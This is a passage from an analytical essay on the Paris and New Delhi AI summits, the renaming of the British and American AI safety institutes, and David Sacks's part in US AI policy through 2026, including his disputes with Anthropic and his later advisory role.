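That plan is sensible for the United States and Britain, which have most of the leading companies and testers, but less good for everyone else. People in the other countries at Bletchley would also suffer in a catastrophe, and a summit gives their governments a rare chance to ask the leading powers what they have done about the risk.

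The organisations that regretted Britain's refusal worried more about the country's reputation than about the statement's text. *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), from the fact-checking charity Full Fact, is typical. The charity's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, feared that Britain would undercut its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. He may be right, but a country could also damage its credibility by signing a statement that dropped the promises made at its own summit.

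On balance, the refusals did little harm to AI safety, because no test, threshold or reporting duty depended on the two countries signing. Leaving the work from Seoul unfinished did more harm. Governments had hoped to propose thresholds in Paris, and they would still have left without doing so if both countries had signed.

### New names for the institutes

On the day Britain refused to sign, Downing Street said it would continue to support "our AI Safety Institute". Within days the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The new name fits the official reason for not signing, that the declaration neglected national security, and suggests that this reason was more than an excuse.

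CSIS reported widespread rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name as well. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes continued testing advanced models after the name changes.

### The United States signs in New Delhi

Some European officials told CSIS after the Paris summit that they were considering asking for an end to the summits because it had produced so little. India held the next one in New Delhi in February 2026, where Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

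Kratsios also rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By this the administration meant that allies would run their own AI with American technology. His position lends some support to what the official told the Financial Times, that multilateralism was the problem in Paris, but it is only indirect evidence because he stated it a year later.

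This time the United States signed. The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact was again non-binding, and the other signatories included the European Union, Britain, China, Russia and Iran, as MeriTalk reported. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) put the number at 86 countries and two international organisations, and Vikaspedia later gave a total of 91. The text contains no concrete commitments. Its seven "pillars" include "secure and trusted AI", AI for science, and access for social empowerment.

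So the United States does not object to every vague declaration, or to signing one alongside China. The New Delhi text includes some of the themes that it reportedly disliked in Paris. According to Vikaspedia, the signatories want the benefits of AI shared equitably and international cooperation strengthened. But they also promise to respect national sovereignty, and none of the seven pillars has "inclusive", "sustainable" or "governance" in its name. The different wording may explain why the United States signed, as may its improving relations with India, the host.

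The companies at the summit endorsed two further voluntary commitments. The United States also gained a more concrete result when India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of computer chips and counter China's AI efforts (Fortune, 2026). Britain was already a member.

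## What part did David Sacks play?

Sacks was one of three officials in charge of turning Trump's new AI policy into a plan, and in the days after the summit he was the most enthusiastic public interpreter of Vance's speech. There is no public evidence that he went to Paris or wrote any of the speech, and he said he deserved no credit for it. His influence is much easier to document from July 2025, when the AI Action Plan was published with his name and two others on it.

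### A part-time job

Trump named Sacks White House AI and crypto czar on 5 December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, 2024). In his announcement, Trump asked him to make the United States the clear leader in both fields and to steer the country away from bias and censorship by large technology companies. Sacks had been PayPal's first chief operating officer, ran the investment firm Craft Ventures, and was one of four regular hosts of the podcast *All-In*.

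Sacks never worked for the government full time. As a "special government employee", he could serve only 130 days, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). He spread them over about fourteen months, an average of roughly two days a week.

The January order made Sacks jointly responsible for the AI Action Plan but did not mention the summit.

Sacks knew Vance before joining the administration. The investor Peter Thiel introduced them in 2021, according to the Washington think tank Third Way, and Sacks later gave money to Vance and raised more for him. This history is not evidence that Sacks contributed to the Paris speech, though it makes that a natural assumption.

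### Paris and the authorship of the speech

Reuters did not name Sacks among the officials it expected in Paris, and the pool reports by Sanger and a colleague do not list him as a guest at either of Vance's afternoon meetings. These omissions prove little, since the list for the meeting with Modi names only Modi, Vance and Vance's wife. Sacks may have been elsewhere in the city, but nobody has shown this.

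When Sacks came on *All-In* later that week, Jason Calacanis, another of the show's hosts, suggested that Sacks "might have workshopped" the speech with Vance. In Speak AI's machine-generated transcript, which garbles some words, Sacks replies that Vance "wrote the speech or at least directed all of it". Sacks said the ideas were Vance's and declined to take "any credit whatsoever".

Sacks's denial is not conclusive, because an adviser loses nothing by giving his boss the credit. The phrase "at least directed" is also consistent with speechwriters having drafted the speech, or with an adviser having commented on a draft. But Sacks said specifically that the ideas were not his. He also sounded like someone who had listened to the speech when he said he didn't think Vance had mentioned China by name. A person who had worked on that passage would probably have known.

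In All-In Podcast's *Winning the AI Race* in July 2025, Vance was asked where his Paris and Munich speeches had come from. He said of Paris that Trump "really wanted me to do this" and that "we" had seen an opportunity to "plant our flag", but he didn't name a writer. When the hosts later asked for a story about working with Sacks, Vance described a lunch in the White House mess where a young staff member was more impressed by Sacks than by Vance.

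What part Sacks played in the US refusal to sign the declaration, if any, is unknown. He talked on *All-In* for about 45 minutes, much of it about the summit and its themes, but did not mention the declaration.

### How Sacks read the speech

Sacks thought the most important moment came at the start, when Vance announced that he would talk about opportunity instead of safety. He called this "almost like a shot across the bow". He said the previous summits had been "exclusively focused on AI safety", as had European regulation, Biden's order and most of the press. He complained that regulators "never talk about the opportunities".

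This history is exaggerated. Both earlier summits had endorsed innovation as well as safety, and the French hosts had already moved away from the focus on safety months before Vance criticized that focus in his speech.

Sacks pointed out that the language about dominating AI came from Trump's executive order "from week one", so the speech was "elaborating on the official policy". The order is the best-documented link between Sacks and the speech. He was one of the officials responsible for carrying it out, and Vance was presenting the same policy abroad. But the order was public, and anyone in the administration could have based a speech on it.

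Sacks praised Vance's warning about regulatory capture and added that lighter rules can be fairer because they let small companies compete on more equal terms. He also called the EU's Digital Services Act a "speed trap for American companies", arguing that European fines fall mostly on them because they lead the market. The comparison doesn't entirely help his case, because it implies that the fined companies broke the rules.

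Sacks said DeepSeek had shown that China was "only maybe months behind". He argued that if the United States hobbled its own companies, China would use the mistake to win rather than copy it. Vance's longer estimate was for hardware, whereas Sacks was talking about AI more broadly, so both may have been right. If Sacks was right, the United States had less time for safety rules that cause delay than Vance's estimate would suggest.

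He ended with an argument he presented as his own, though he saw "a hint" of it in the speech. Calling himself a "techno realist", he said that technology is going to happen and that trying to stop it "is like ordering the tides to stop", so the United States might as well lead. This is a reasonable argument against one country giving up AI on its own. It is a poor argument against safety work, because people can protect themselves from something they can't stop. The comparison is also misleading, because a few companies and governments decide how fast AI advances, and they can change their minds.

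### Jobs and the limits of prediction

Calacanis expected self-driving cars to destroy millions of driving jobs within ten years. Sacks called this "a huge assumption" and part of "the doomerism". He said that after two and a half years, AI was a better search engine that also helped high-school students cheat on their essays.

He said that a new technology makes workers more productive, changes the content of some jobs, and eliminates others. The first two effects had always been bigger than the third, he said, and there was no evidence that AI would be different. He expected a wave of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, later in 2025, but he saw "no evidence yet" that they would work completely unsupervised and replace people. If workers did suffer, he thought the government could deal with it then.

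He made a similar argument about regulation. He said the Europeans assumed they could predict the future accurately enough to write rules now that would avoid all later risks, which he called "a false level of certainty".

Sacks's best point was that it was too early to predict AI's dangers. That is a reason not to write detailed rules for systems that nobody has built, but a much weaker reason to oppose testing and reporting, which help a government find out what it does not know. He was also selective about uncertainty, since he was fairly confident that AI's effects on employment would follow the historical pattern.

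### What the similarities can show

Vance and Sacks agreed about nearly everything that week, but Vance already held some of these views when Trump appointed Sacks in December 2024. That July, as a senator, Vance told a Commerce Committee hearing that large technology companies were warning about AI's dangers and asking for quick regulation, and he worried that the resulting rules would help those companies.

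Other parts of the speech also have earlier public sources. Trump's announcement of the appointment and the January order both combined American leadership with opposition to bias and censorship. The complaint about regulatory capture was common among technology investors, and France's AI commission had made it too, so its presence in the speech doesn't show that it came from Sacks.

The resemblance shows that the two men shared a position, but it doesn't show that either took it from the other. They had known each other for more than three years, and ideas could have passed both ways in private. A marked-up draft, an email or a speechwriter's recollection would be much better evidence of influence, but nobody has published one.

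### The AI Action Plan

The plan came out on 23 July 2025, almost exactly 180 days after the order that required it. Sacks, who co-wrote it, presented it at a launch event in Washington called "Winning the AI Race", which his podcast, *All-In*, hosted with the Hill and Valley group of legislators and technology investors. Fortune (2025) reported that he and his fellow hosts went through the 28-page document on stage and interviewed guests including Vance, Kratsios and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

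Sacks's role in the plan is documented, as its introduction carries his name alongside those of Kratsios and Marco Rubio, who was then acting as national security adviser. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of it follows the Paris speech closely. It tells agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when they distribute AI-related funding.

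But the plan gives more weight to safety than the speech did. It directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. It also calls for research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them. Sacks therefore put his name to some of the work that Vance had left out in Paris, as long as the government worked in partnership with the companies and did not require them to ask permission.

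### The quarrel with Anthropic

Vance had not named the companies he suspected of wanting rules for their own benefit, but in October 2025 Sacks named Anthropic. Responding to an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark about his fears of AI, Sacks accused the company of spreading fear to obtain laws that would benefit it and bury smaller start-ups in paperwork, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. He was guessing at Anthropic's motives. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, made his own guess about Sacks's motives, telling TechCrunch that he thought Sacks was worried about the growth of the AI safety movement.

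Sacks kept making this argument in 2026. In January he warned that too much "pessimism" could cost the United States the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). In August he said that Anthropic's Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

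If safety rules protected all the leading companies from newcomers, one would expect all of them to want such rules. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals had "met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks could answer that rules may favour one established company over the others, such as the one that already spends the most on safety. That is possible, but it is a narrower charge, and whether it is true depends on what a particular rule would require.

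### His investments

Critics similarly accused Sacks of standing to gain from the policies he recommended. He had sold some of his holdings. According to a government ethics memo cited in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025), he and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in crypto after his appointment, at least $85 million of it his own.

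The dispute in late 2025 was about the investments Sacks had kept. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that he still had hundreds of technology investments. Critics said his government paperwork gave him "carte blanche" to shape policy despite them. The watchdog group Revolving Door Project went further in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), accusing him of steering AI policy "to the benefit of industry". Sacks denied a conflict of interest and wrote on X in November 2025 that he had already rebutted the accusations in detail.

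The critics have a fair complaint about the arrangement, because an official with that many technology investments will rarely face an AI decision that affects none of them. Selling his crypto holdings does not solve this. But his investments do not show that he recommended light regulation for the money, any more than Anthropic's commercial interests show that it is insincere about danger. They also do not show who wrote the Paris speech.

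### Out of the White House

Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that he was stepping down because his time as a special government employee had run out. He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of people from industry and universities, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Reuters reported that Sacks told Bloomberg Television he could now make recommendations on more than AI.

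The arrival of Anthropic's Mythos is a better explanation for the administration's new interest, that May, in reviewing models, though Sacks's critics might take that interest as proof that he had been the obstacle. Mythos changed his own language as well. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he accepts that some advanced models raise serious cybersecurity concerns. He describes Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", whereas in February 2025 he had been talking about a better search engine.

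Sacks did not conclude that the government needed broad new powers. In the same interview he called AI "the new climate change", an "imminent catastrophe" with "very little evidence to support it". He said he was open to evidence and would want to act on a real problem, though not in a "knee-jerk way". In September 2026, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

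That month Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for help to slow down the development of the most advanced models. Sacks told them to slow down without it, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He argued that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was to "agree not to build it". He said they should stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would override product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models.

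This argument has some merit, since a company that believes its next model could be catastrophic does not need a law before it stops. But a company that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful rival, which is why the laboratories wanted to slow down together. Antitrust law makes agreements between competitors risky, and a post on X by a former official would not protect them in court. Sacks had also argued the opposite about China on *All-In*: "If we slow down the train, they're just gonna win." If that was still true, it was strange to encourage voluntary restraint by two American companies.

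Sacks preferred to rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a defective product can sue its maker. This gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to foresee every risk, so it fits his view of regulators. Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth. Constantin noted that the European Union would apply strict liability to software from 9 December 2026, so victims would not have to prove the maker was careless. The EU has this rule in addition to its AI Act.

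### Trump's "Super Intelligence Force"

Sacks had left the companies to decide whether to slow down, but Trump was less willing to let them do so. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reports that in September 2026 he promised to create an "AI Force", said he would not allow a slowdown, and called the fear that superintelligence might threaten human existence a hoax.

A few weeks later, Trump met the leaders of the largest American AI companies and then announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He had recently associated superintelligence with a hoax. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, would lead the force, and Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would be members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

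The choice of Clayton suggests that the White House had come to see advanced AI partly as a matter for the intelligence agencies. In early 2025, its best-known official on AI had been a technology investor. The choice does not show that the administration had accepted the case for binding safety rules, which Amodei was still asking Congress for on 1 December 2026.
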